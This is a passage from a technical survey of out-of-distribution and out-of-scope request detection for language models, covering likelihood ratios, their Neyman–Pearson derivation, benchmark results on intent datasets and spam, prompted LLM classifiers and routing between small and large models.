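Both models assigned higher likelihoods to the unfamiliar images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of about 1.08 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few outliers did not cause the gap, and two other kinds of generative model failed in the same way. The failure did not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

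A biased coin helps explain how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, so a detector that flags improbable sequences would accept it, even though it practically never occurs. Very simple images may be a similar case, since a model can easily predict their flat areas whatever data it was trained on.

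### Length and common wording

Text has an even simpler version of this problem, because every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, which makes long texts less probable than short ones. If every token had a log-probability of −3, a typical 289-token newsgroup post would total −867 and a typical 19-token SST-2 excerpt would total −57. For the excerpt to score as more novel than the post, its tokens would need an average log-probability below −45, or a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ each.

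Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect but leaves another. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe an input as a mixture of a background part and a semantic part. In text, the background would be frequent function words, and the semantic part would be the words that carry the meaning. The background can dominate the likelihood. A valid request to send $40 to someone called Priya contains an amount and a name that are hard for any model to predict, so an unsupported request made up of common phrases can easily have a higher probability per token.

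Ren, Liu and colleagues found this kind of effect in DNA. The likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which differs between groups of bacteria but is little help in telling whether a class is new. Likelihood detected new classes with an AUROC of only 62.6%.

### Deriving the likelihood ratio

Suppose we knew both the distribution of ID texts, p_in, and the distribution of OOD texts, p_out. A detector flags some set R of texts. Its false-alarm rate and its catch rate are

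F(R) = sum over x in R of p_in(x)

C(R) = sum over x in R of p_out(x)

We want the highest catch rate with a false-alarm rate of at most α. Flagging a text x adds p_in(x) to the false-alarm rate and p_out(x) to the catch rate, so the detector should flag the texts with the highest ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best set, R*, contains every text for which this ratio is above a threshold λ, chosen so that F(R*) = α.

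To see why, compare R* with any other set R that stays within the budget. Texts that only R* contains have p_out(x) > λ · p_in(x), and texts that only R contains have p_out(x) ≤ λ · p_in(x). Adding up the differences gives

C(R*) − C(R) ≥ λ · [F(R*) − F(R)] ≥ 0

No other set catches more. The ideal score is therefore

s(x) = log p_out(x) − log p_in(x)

A language model trained on ID text can estimate p_in. But nobody knows in advance what the OOD texts will be, so p_out has to be approximated with another distribution, and the lemma's guarantee holds only as far as that approximation is accurate. Using the raw likelihood amounts to treating p_out as constant. For text, this assumes that OOD inputs are mostly gibberish, because random strings vastly outnumber meaningful sentences.

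In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use a pretrained language model as the substitute and the same model after fine-tuning on ID text as p_in:

s(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x)

This assumes that unfamiliar inputs will be ordinary human language, which the base model has learned to predict.

### A worked example

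Suppose an ID text has a log-probability of −60 under the base model and −42 after fine-tuning, while a short OOD text has log-probabilities of −20 and −23, respectively.

| Text | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Raw score | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | −60 | −42 | 42 | −18 |
| Foreign | −20 | −23 | 23 | 3 |

Under the raw score, the foreign text ranks as more familiar than the ID text because the fine-tuned model gives it a much higher probability. The ratio reverses this order because fine-tuning made the ID text about 66 million (e¹⁸) times as probable and the foreign text about one-twentieth as probable.

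Dividing by length might also have fixed this case, depending on the token counts. If the in-distribution text has 20 tokens and the foreign text has 6, their raw scores per token are 2.1 and 3.8, which is the right order. If they have 12 and 10 tokens, the scores are 3.5 and 2.3, so the foreign text still looks more familiar, and only the ratio puts them in the right order.

The ratio still depends partly on length, because the gains from fine-tuning add up over tokens. If fine-tuning raised the log-probability of every token by 0.1, in ID and OOD text alike, a 289-token post would score −28.9 and a 19-token excerpt −1.9. The ratio would separate the two even though their gains per token were the same.

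### Background models trained on noise

Ren, Liu and colleagues had no general pretrained model to compare with, so they trained a second model on corrupted copies of the ID data, usually replacing 10–20% of the values at random. The corruption damages the semantic part and largely preserves the background, so the background should cancel in the ratio.

AUROC rose from 8.9% to 99.4% for digits against clothing, from 9.5% to 93.0% for house numbers against CIFAR-10, and from 62.6% to 75.5% on DNA. In the clothing images, the raw likelihood had correlated strongly with the number of black background pixels (0.85). Choosing the amount of noise required some OOD examples, although these came from different sources than the test examples.

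Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*. They trained one LSTM language model on requests to an assistant and another on copies of those requests in which each word had a 50% chance of being replaced. They drew the replacements with equal probability, in proportion to word frequency, or in proportion to the square root of word frequency.

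They also tried a generative classifier, which learns a separate text distribution p(x | y) for each intent label y. The likelihood of a text x is the sum of p(y) · p(x | y) over the labels. The table gives AUROC (%), averaged over five runs on ROSTD and five choices of held-out intents on SNIPS.

| Score | ROSTD, no labels | ROSTD, labels | SNIPS, no labels | SNIPS, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
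| Likelihood | 95.4 | 97.4 | 81.7 | 85.2 |
| Ratio, equal probability | 94.7 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| Ratio, frequency | 93.6 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Ratio, square root of frequency | 96.4 | 98.2 | 92.7 | 94.2 |

The likelihood ratio beat the plain likelihood by a wide margin on SNIPS. On ROSTD without labels, however, two of the three kinds of noise made AUROC worse, although Gangal and colleagues write that the ratio always beat the plain likelihood. The benefit therefore depends on the choice of noise, which is hard to make without OOD examples.

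Podolskiy and colleagues found that their LSTM ratio trailed RoBERTa on all three of their intent datasets. They suggest that noise works poorly in language because the background model can still learn meaning from the corrupted requests, and because its training varies a lot from run to run with a vocabulary so much larger than DNA's four letters. If half the words in "set an alarm for six" change, "alarm" still has an even chance of surviving, and the background model also sees too little fluent text to learn the background well.

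### From GPT-2 to Llama

A pretrained model avoids both problems. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels*, used GPT-2 without fine-tuning as the background model and found it better than the noise-trained one. They also tested a version that divides both log-probabilities by the number of tokens:

s(x) = (1/T) · [log p_base(x) − log p_ID(x)]

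Likelihood methods often needed length normalisation, and even with it they performed worse than a method based on embeddings. That method clusters the unlabelled ID texts while a contrastive loss keeps each text's embedding close to that of a slightly altered copy. It then uses a mixture of Gaussians to estimate how densely ID texts surround a new text. On three of four datasets, it performed almost as well as methods that use labels.

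Zhang, Xiao and colleagues argue that the ratio performed worse because GPT-2 was too small. They used Llama 2 and Mistral, and fine-tuned them with LoRA in most tests. LoRA lets a developer store one copy of the model and switch the added matrices on and off, though each text still needs two passes. The fine-tuning must teach the model to predict the ID texts themselves, so a LLaMA classifier whose training loss covers only the label names does not provide p_in.

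### Results on unrelated text

The table gives AUROC (%) for Llama-2-7B with 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution dataset, next to the average text lengths that Chen and colleagues measured in their study of fine-tuning.

| OOD text | Average length in tokens | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi30K | 13 | 0.2 | 100.0 |
| SST-2 | 19 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| NewsCategory | 30 | 1.4 | 100.0 |
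| RTE | 48 | 6.3 | 100.0 |
| IMDB | 230 | 75.5 | 100.0 |

An AUROC of 0.8% on SST-2 means that the raw likelihood ordered almost every pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples wrongly. Reversing the score would give 99.2%, so the likelihood separated the two datasets almost perfectly, but in the opposite direction from the one the detector assumed. A developer could not safely reverse the score in general, because that would lower the AUROC on IMDB to 24.5%.

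Text length probably explains most of this pattern. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues define the likelihood as a product of token probabilities, without dividing by length, and attribute the low values to the much greater length of the newsgroup posts. Also, the longer the OOD texts, the higher the AUROC of the raw likelihood. Length alone might therefore be almost enough to separate the two datasets in the SST-2 pair, as it might be for the distance scores on frozen encoders.

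The ratio's perfect score on SST-2 is not strong evidence for the theory behind it either, because length can now help the ratio, as in the example of a 0.1 gain per token. The result on IMDB is more convincing because the reviews are nearly as long as the posts. The ratio wrongly accepted 0.1% of reviews there, while the frozen RoBERTa of Uppaal and colleagues accepted 1.2%. Distance scores on frozen encoders and on LLaMA had already detected these far shifts almost perfectly, so the ratio had little room to improve on them.

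### Results on unsupported requests

Requests to an assistant have similar lengths, so they are a better test. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues reran three earlier methods on the same data splits. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, both in %.

| Method | Intent labels | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangal and colleagues | No | 98.1 / 7.7 | 95.5 / 19.2 | 88.3 / 46.3 |
| Jin and colleagues | No | 99.0 / 4.1 | 96.3 / 14.5 | 90.2 / 41.7 |
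| Llama-2-7B, raw likelihood | No | 96.0 / 16.8 | 91.2 / 39.1 | 82.1 / 53.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, ratio | No | 99.4 / 2.3 | 99.3 / 2.9 | 91.7 / 38.4 |
| Podolskiy and colleagues | Yes | 99.8 / 0.8 | 97.8 / 12.0 | 98.2 / 9.2 |

The ratio did best among the methods that used no labels, and on SNIPS it also beat the fine-tuned RoBERTa of Podolskiy and colleagues. However, the SNIPS test used only one split, with weather and restaurant bookings as the unsupported intents, and these are fairly distinct from the other five. Treating only one of the two similar search intents as unsupported would probably have made the test much harder.

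On CLINC150, the ratio accepted four times as many out-of-scope requests as the method with labels. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that labels help more on this dataset because it has 150 intents. Valid and out-of-scope requests also share a style, which may matter because fine-tuning probably raises the probability of both.

The comparison doesn't fully establish how much the ratio itself contributes. Wu and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 from random weights and scored texts by their per-token likelihood, without a background model. This did about as well as Llama's ratio on CLINC150 and ROSTD, although the two studies' test sets may differ slightly. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' raw score may be weak because it isn't normalised for length. Their notation also suggests that it comes from the base model, not the fine-tuned one.

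Model size is an equally uncertain explanation for the improvement over Jin and colleagues' findings. Increasing the model from 7 to 13 billion parameters changed the ratio's AUROC by at most 0.2 points on these three datasets, and the comparison does not include a GPT-2 ratio on the same splits. Llama was also trained on far more text than GPT-2, which may matter as much as its size.

### Where the assumption fails: spam

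Spam detection is a test of the idea that unfamiliar text is ordinary language. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B only on legitimate messages, and in a second version they also fine-tuned the background model on spam. The table gives AUROC (%).

| Dataset | Raw likelihood | Ratio, no spam examples | Ratio, background trained on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingSpam | 55.2 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
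| Enron | 72.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| SpamAssassin | 96.4 | 96.0 | 99.8 |
| SMS | 96.0 | 86.6 | 100.0 |

On SMS messages, the ratio without spam examples wrongly accepted 48.7% of spam, compared with 8.8% for the raw likelihood. The misspellings common in spam and the technical headers in SpamAssassin's emails do not resemble normal prose. If both models assign a garbled word the same low probability, the word raises the raw score considerably but does not change the ratio. The larger Llama did even worse on SMS, with an AUROC of 81.0%.

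Training the background model on spam fixes the problem, as expected from the lemma, because the model is then close to the real p_out. But the task is then ordinary classification with labelled examples. A support vector machine trained on labelled messages reached 99.7% on SMS and requires far less compute.

### Scoring the answer as well as the question

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also looked for questions outside the field of a specialised chatbot. They reasoned that a short question contains too little information to identify it as out of field, but that a specialised model's bad answer can reveal this. For example, a model fine-tuned on mathematics calculated the percentage of US states that have nuclear power plants when asked whether the country has any.

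They therefore had the fine-tuned model answer each question and computed ratios for the question, the answer, the two together, and the answer given the question. The table shows AUROC (%) for three 7-billion-parameter models, with general yes-or-no questions from BoolQ as the OOD data.

| Model's field (ID questions) | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 13.0 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 75.1 |
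| Law (CaseHOLD) | 38.7 | 88.8 | 26.9 | 13.1 |
| Medicine (PubMedQA) | 92.7 | 80.1 | 90.7 | 35.2 |

A different ratio performed best in each field. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues recommend the ratio for the answer alone as consistently the best, but their results show only that it fails least badly. Its lowest AUROC in any test was 49.6%, about the same as guessing, while each of the other three fell below 25% at least once. A developer would need OOD questions to choose among the ratios.

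### Perplexity of generated text

Models that summarise or translate offer another probability, that of the text they write. For an input x and an output of L tokens y₁ to y_L, the logarithm of the perplexity is

−(1/L) · sum over l of log p(y_l | y₁, …, y_{l−1}, x)

This measures confidence in the output rather than familiarity of the input. For a classifier that writes its label as text, the closest counterpart is maximum softmax probability (MSP).

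*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) compared likelihood scores with distances between embeddings and found that the distances detected OOD inputs much better in both summarization and translation. It also studied selective generation, in which a system withholds outputs that are likely to be poor. Perplexity was a reasonable guide to quality on familiar inputs, but combining it with an embedding-based OOD score worked much better when the inputs had shifted.

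Hofmann and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 and got a more mixed result. The table gives their averages (%) for scores computed from the output. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and AP-OOD is their own attention-based method.

| Score | Summarisation, AUROC | Summarisation, FPR95 | Translation, AUROC | Translation, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
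| Perplexity | 63.8 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 77.1 |
| Entropy | 79.3 | 56.3 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.0 | 41.5 | 71.5 | 84.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 88.5 | 39.0 | 74.4 | 81.1 |
| AP-OOD | 96.4 | 16.3 | 77.4 | 70.4 |

In summarisation, perplexity was the weakest score. With BBC articles as ID and CNN and Daily Mail articles as OOD, its AUROC was 41.7%, so the model was usually more confident on the OOD articles. This may be partly because summarisers trained on BBC articles sometimes respond to a CNN article with a memorised stock sentence about image copyright, which a model can produce with high confidence.

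In translation, perplexity had a lower FPR95 than either standard distance score, though nearest-neighbour distance still had the higher AUROC. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference between translation and summarization to the number of good outputs. The source sentence largely determines a translation, so uncertainty about the next word suggests an unfamiliar input. An article has many equally good summaries, so the next word is uncertain even when the article is familiar. The translation results are averages, and perplexity's AUROC varied widely between sources, with 91.3% on IT texts and 45.1% on legal ones.

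## Asking a large language model whether a request is out of scope

A large language model can reject a request without a score computed from embeddings or likelihoods. The developer writes a prompt that lists the supported intents, adds an option such as "unknown", and asks which one fits the request. *Beyond the Known* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt of this kind that also gives the model the role of an out-of-domain intent detector. Such a prompt is zero-shot, and adding example requests for each intent makes it few-shot.

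With a large language model, the list of intents in the prompt defines the scope, whereas the detectors described so far learn it from ID text. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) shows the practical difference by splitting CLINC150's 150 intents into two sets of 75, as if they belonged to two apps. A RoBERTa model trained on the first app's intents correctly classified 96.8% of that app's requests and none of the second app's, because it had no outputs for the new labels. Claude, given each app's list, correctly classified 94.3% of the first app's requests and 93.9% of the second's without any training on either app's requests.

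### Claude and RoBERTa on CLINC150

Rodrigues and Vas also compared the two models on CLINC150's own out-of-scope requests. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 (claude-haiku-4-5) a zero-shot prompt containing the label names, including "oos", and the answer format. Their RoBERTa Base learned "oos" as a 151st label from the 250 out-of-scope requests in the training set, so it used no threshold or distance score. The third system was a bag-of-words classifier trained the same way. In the table, precision and the share of valid requests rejected are calculated from the published recall and F1. All figures are percentages.

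| System | Valid requests classified correctly | Out-of-scope recall | Precision | F1 | Valid requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 90.7 | 36.4 | 89 | 51.7 | 1.0 |
| RoBERTa | 96.0 | 58.1 | 98 | 73.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude | 89.2 | 85.6 | 84 | 85.0 | 3.5 |

Claude caught far more out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa, but it also rejected about 14 times as many valid ones (roughly 158 versus 11) and assigned the wrong intent to more of the valid requests it accepted. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 88.5% for Claude and 89.1% for RoBERTa.

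RoBERTa's low recall is mostly due to the extra out-of-scope label. The BERT that Larson and colleagues trained the same way had almost the same recall (59.2%). Comparing Claude with a distance score would have been fairer. The fine-tuned RoBERTa of Podolskiy and colleagues caught 92.7% of out-of-scope requests using Mahalanobis distance and a threshold that rejects 5% of valid requests. On this test set, that corresponds to an F1 of about 86%, slightly above Claude's.

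If the ROC curve through their results has the usual shape, recall would be about 89% at Claude's false-alarm rate of 3.5%. RoBERTa would probably also remain the better classifier of valid requests, since rejecting another 5% of them could lower its accuracy from 96% to 91% at worst. The experiment therefore shows that a prompted model can come close to a good detector without the 15,000 labelled requests the detector needs, but not that prompting detects out-of-scope requests better.

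### Earlier models accepted too much

Wang and colleagues got much worse results. They tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, treating a quarter, half or three quarters of the intents in CLINC150 and BANKING77 as supported and the rest as unsupported. On CLINC150, its recall on unsupported requests fell from 58% to 37% and then 33% as the number of supported intents grew. On BANKING77, it fell from 39% to 22% and then 16%. Recall for UniNL, a fine-tuned model with a nearest-neighbour score, stayed between 77% and 93%.

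A further experiment used banking intents, with 20 unsupported and varying numbers of supported intents and examples in the prompt. The table gives recall on unsupported requests (%).

| Supported intents | No examples | One per intent | Five per intent | UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 90.9 |
| 10 | 51.7 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 89.1 |
| 20 | 48.5 | 62.4 | 65.8 | 87.9 |
| 30 | 30.6 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 78.1 |
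| 40 | 31.9 | 45.6 | 32.8 | 77.3 |

Examples helped a lot when the list of intents was short. With 40 intents, going from one example to five raised accuracy on valid requests from 76.5% to 86.8% but lowered recall on unsupported requests by 13 points. The extra examples apparently made the model more likely to accept both valid and unsupported requests.

*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) tested seven models from the Claude and Mistral families on requests from real users, drawn from the three HINT3 chatbot datasets and three shopping datasets from Amazon. The prompts contained a description of each intent, the training examples most similar to the request, and an instruction to reason before answering. Mistral Large had the highest average recall on out-of-scope requests, 64.1%, and Claude 3 Haiku had 60.1%.

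The small classifier used for comparison, a fine-tuned sentence encoder called SetFit, had an average recall of 37.8%. Training it on artificial out-of-scope requests, made by deleting keywords from valid requests or replacing them with random letters, raised this to 48.9%. The best large models outperformed SetFit, as Claude outperformed the small classifier in 2026, but they missed more than a third of out-of-scope requests.

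### Why the results disagree

Newer models could explain the better results, since Claude Haiku 4.5 handled a list of 150 intents, far longer than the lists on which GPT-3.5 was failing. But a better classifier isn't necessarily better at rejecting unsupported requests. In Wang and colleagues' test with 20 supported intents, GPT-4 classified 87.5% of valid requests correctly and GPT-3.5 74.8%, yet their recall on unsupported requests was almost the same (49.5% and 48.5%, respectively).

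Results from late 2026 also vary widely between models. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) reports tests of 22 models on 762 synthetic customer requests, each with a list of 4 to 21 options. Of these requests, 144 matched none of the supported intents. Some of the models were decision models, which choose among options supplied with each request and return a probability for each option. The table shows some of the results, as percentages.

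| Model | Supported requests classified correctly | Recall on unsupported requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Decision-1 (decision model) | 83.3 | 86.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 86.4 | 81.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90.5 | 29.2 |
| OpenJev (decision model) | 92.2 | 27.1 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 is newer than the model Rodrigues and Vas tested and was given a much shorter list, but it caught only 29% of unsupported requests. Much of the difference among the stronger models is in how readily they choose "none". Haiku 5.5 classified about 25 more supported requests correctly than Gemini 3.8 Flash but missed 80 more unsupported ones.

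The kind of unsupported request probably matters as well. Wang and colleagues mostly used held-out intents, which are often close to supported ones, while Rodrigues and Vas used CLINC150's original out-of-scope requests. Held-out intents are also harder for fine-tuned encoders to detect. No experiment here tests the same prompted model on both kinds of request with the same list, so the effect of the newer model can't be separated from that of the easier requests.

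The number of intents given to the model has a clearer effect. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) used a keyword search to select the 2, 5 or 10 CLINC150 intents that best matched each request, and gave the model only those. As the list grew from 2 to 10 intents, recall on out-of-scope requests fell from 85% to 63% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 84% to 75% for Jev, a decision model. Recall rose from 83% to 99% for Laya, another decision model, but Laya also came to reject 49% of the valid requests whose intent was on the list.

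The search can leave the right intent off a short list. With two options, it left out the correct intent for 31 of 300 valid requests and Qwen rejected another 17, so at least 48 could not get the right answer. With ten options, the total was 12.

Long prompts caused a different failure in the older model. When Wang and colleagues listed all 150 CLINC150 intents, GPT-3.5 answered about 8.5% of the test requests with a label that was neither on the list nor "unknown". For example, it labeled a question about prime numbers "math". A developer could treat any invented label as a rejection, which would have been correct for the prime number question.

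Detection also depends on how the scope is described, especially on how broad each intent is. Arora, Jain and Merugu started from 20 narrow shopping intents, such as asking for laptops within a budget or with easy returns, and merged random groups of them into broader ones. Broader intents and longer lists of intents both made the large models worse at detecting out-of-scope requests, and affected them more than SetFit. If one intent covers laptops chosen by budget or delivery date, a request for laptops with easy returns is out of scope but resembles the requests that are in scope. Breadth had little effect on how accurately the large models classified in-scope requests, so a test using only those requests would not reveal the problem.

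None of these factors explains every result. Claude 3 Haiku detected 59.3% of the out-of-scope requests in one of the Amazon datasets and 3.6% in another with the same 13 intents. The second dataset came from a question-and-answer forum and covered more kinds of product, but it had only 56 out-of-scope requests, and the model detected two of them.

### Passing uncertain requests to a large model

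A prompted model is slow compared with an encoder. Rodrigues and Vas measured a median of 981 milliseconds per request for Claude and 2.4 for RoBERTa, and estimated Claude's price at $0.25 per 1,000 requests. Routing limits the delay and cost by using the large model only when a small classifier is unsure:

1. The small classifier predicts an intent.
2. An uncertainty score measures how reliable the prediction looks.
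3. If the score is below a threshold, the system keeps the prediction.
4. Otherwise, the large model chooses an intent or rejects the request.

To decide which requests to route to a large model, Arora, Jain and Merugu measured SetFit's uncertainty by running it up to 20 times with a random tenth of its internal values switched off and checking whether the predicted label changed. With Claude 3 Haiku as the large model and 20 runs, average F1 was 69.7%, between SetFit's 65.8% and Haiku's 73.6%, and the average delay fell from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds. Their headline claim that routing comes within about 2% of the large model excludes the forum dataset, where F1 was 48.5% with routing and 61.9% with Haiku alone. SetFit caught none of the out-of-scope requests there, and routing helps little when the small classifier is confidently wrong.

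UDRIL, the system in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, uses DistilBERT as the small classifier. It learns a set of reference points from the training embeddings and measures the error in reconstructing a new request's embedding from a combination of them. If the error is above a threshold, Llama 3.1 8B receives descriptions of DistilBERT's top three intents and chooses one of those intents or "out of scope".

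The developers fine-tuned the large model for this choice without any real out-of-scope requests. For each valid training request, they added a copy paired with three wrong intents, with "out of scope" as the right answer. They needed only five requests per intent. The table gives F1 (%) at different levels of routing, both averaged over the three HINT3 datasets and for the developers' own assistant.

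| Requests sent to Llama | HINT3, not fine-tuned | HINT3, fine-tuned | Own assistant, not fine-tuned | Own assistant, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 60.7 | 72.2 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| Moderate number | 62.4 | 75.2 | 82.6 | 85.7 |
| Many | 62.8 | 76.1 | 79.0 | 85.3 |
| All | 62.3 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 85.0 |

Sending every request to Llama was never the best option. On the developers' own assistant, results got steadily worse as Llama, without fine-tuning, handled more requests, because it was replacing good predictions by DistilBERT. When Llama handled every request, fine-tuning raised its recall on that assistant's out-of-scope requests from 40.3% to 69.8%, with almost no loss of precision. The paper reports no measured delays or prices.

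DistilBERT cannot reject a request itself, so the system's recall is the share of out-of-scope requests that reach Llama multiplied by the share of those that Llama rejects. On Curekart, the fitness supplement dataset in HINT3, the router passed on between 70% and 96% of out-of-scope requests, depending on the threshold. At the strictest threshold, recall was 74.4%, so Llama rejected about 78% of the out-of-scope requests it received. At the loosest threshold, recall could not exceed 70% even if Llama rejected every out-of-scope request it received.

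*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* describes a router that fine-tunes five copies of BERT on ten examples per intent and treats a prediction as uncertain when the copies' probabilities disagree. The router also shortens the large model's list of intents, adding the most probable ones first until their combined probability reaches 85%. This removed about 80% of the intents for MIntRec2.0, the television dialogue dataset, and about half for MPGT, the hospital receptionist dataset. The shortened list contained the right intent slightly more than 90% of the time. Each cell in the table gives overall accuracy, then F1 on out-of-scope utterances (%).

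| System | MPGT | MIntRec2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone, rejecting uncertain cases | 56.3 / 40.7 | 34.6 / 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B alone | 78.8 / 35.9 | 35.8 / 35.1 |
| Routing, full list | 79.4 / 33.3 | 33.4 / 28.5 |
| Routing, shortened list | 81.9 / 45.0 | 34.0 / 29.5 |

On MPGT, shortening the list improved both accuracy and rejection. On MIntRec2.0, routing made rejection much worse than with BERT alone, because BERT alone rejects every uncertain utterance, while the router sends them to a large model that accepts many of them. BERT's score is not impressive either, since about 38% of the utterances in MIntRec2.0 are out of scope and flagging every utterance would give an F1 of around 55%. People given ten examples per intent reached only 62.8%.

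Routing with a shortened list reduced the average delay on MPGT from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds with Mixtral 8×7B and from 4.0 to 2.2 seconds with Llama 3 70B. The study does not report the delay for DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate of the three models. Delays also vary between users, since most users whose requests stay with BERT get an answer almost immediately, while the others wait for both models.

### Test requests in the training data

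CLINC150 and BANKING77 have been public since 2019 and 2020, so a large language model may have been pretrained on their test requests and labels. In *IntentGPT* (2024), GPT-4 could describe both datasets, including their domains, sizes and splits. When asked for examples, it produced requests that were not in either dataset. These examples are weak evidence against memorisation, because a model can benefit from text it was trained on without being able to reproduce it.

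Exposure to the datasets evidently does not guarantee good results, since GPT-3.5 did badly on both, but it could have helped Claude Haiku 4.5. Rodrigues and Vas do not test for this. Laskar and colleagues used unpublished data partly to avoid the problem. Claude Haiku 5.5's low recall on their requests could mean that public benchmarks overstate how well prompted models perform, but the model, the intents and the requests all differ from those in the CLINC150 test. A better check would compare one model's recall on CLINC150's out-of-scope requests with its recall on new ones written by the same procedure.

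### A verdict without a threshold

A prompted model normally returns a label and no score, so a developer who wants fewer false alarms has no threshold to adjust. This also makes AUROC misleading. Arora, Jain and Merugu computed it for models available only through an API by giving every accepted request one score and every rejected request another. With only two scores, the area under the curve is simply the average of recall and the share of valid requests accepted:

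AUROC = ½ · [recall + (1 − false-alarm rate)]

For Claude on CLINC150, this gives ½ · (85.6% + 96.5%), or about 91%. RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 98.4%, but most of the gap comes from reducing Claude's answers to a single point on the ROC curve.

The probability of the generated answer could substitute for a score, but it depends on how the model phrases the label. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 small models in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*. They considered these probabilities usable for only one of their datasets, whose 60 intents mostly have names of one or two words, and they call even that result approximate.

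If the model's weights are available, the missing score can be computed from its embeddings. Arora, Jain and Merugu first had Mistral 7B choose an intent without the option to reject. They then compared the last token's vector with those of that intent's training examples, and rejected the request if the average cosine similarity was too low. On Curekart, recall on out-of-scope requests rose from 37.6% to 78.2%, while accuracy on valid requests fell from 86.3% to 73.6%, a trade-off that depends on the similarity threshold.

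Decision models return probabilities directly, but a request may be unsupported even when confidence is high. In the tests by Laskar and colleagues, Jev was right 78.7% of the time overall and 97.1% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%. In 12 of its 14 errors at that confidence level, it assigned an intent to an unsupported request.

Thresholds on these probabilities also transfer badly between tasks. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* set Jev's threshold on descriptions of companies, animals and other entities, aiming to reject at most 5% of texts whose correct label was available. The same threshold rejected 69% of emotion-labelled texts whose correct label was available. A threshold set on the emotion texts turned rejection off entirely. Recalibrating on 80 labelled pairs usually helped, but it requires task data that prompting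 was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The wording of the intents

The list of options defines the scope, so its wording can change the model's answer. The same benchmark replaced the names of the options with neutral codes such as "option_003" and kept their descriptions. Qwen2.5-7B's detection rate for missing labels then fell by 20 percentage points on news topics and 31 on entity types. Each test used at most 20 texts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Arora, Jain and Merugu also replaced intent names with codes so that the models wouldn't rely on the names. This may have lowered the recall they measured.

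The wording of the "none" option can matter as well. On the emotion texts, replacing the general "none of the listed options" with a sentence about emotions raised Laya's detection rate by 25 points but made no difference for Jev or Qwen. Wang and colleagues varied the rest of the prompt for Llama 2 70B. Recall on unsupported requests was 49% with the original prompt, 42% when the model had to give its reasons first, and 28% when it had to name the new intent.

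Some confusion comes from the intents themselves. Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 models on requests to a voice assistant, and the most common error for 21 of them was confusing "play music" with "music query". A developer can rename such intents without retraining the model, but each change to the list can also affect which requests the model treats as unsupported, so the developer has to test both supported and unsupported requests again.
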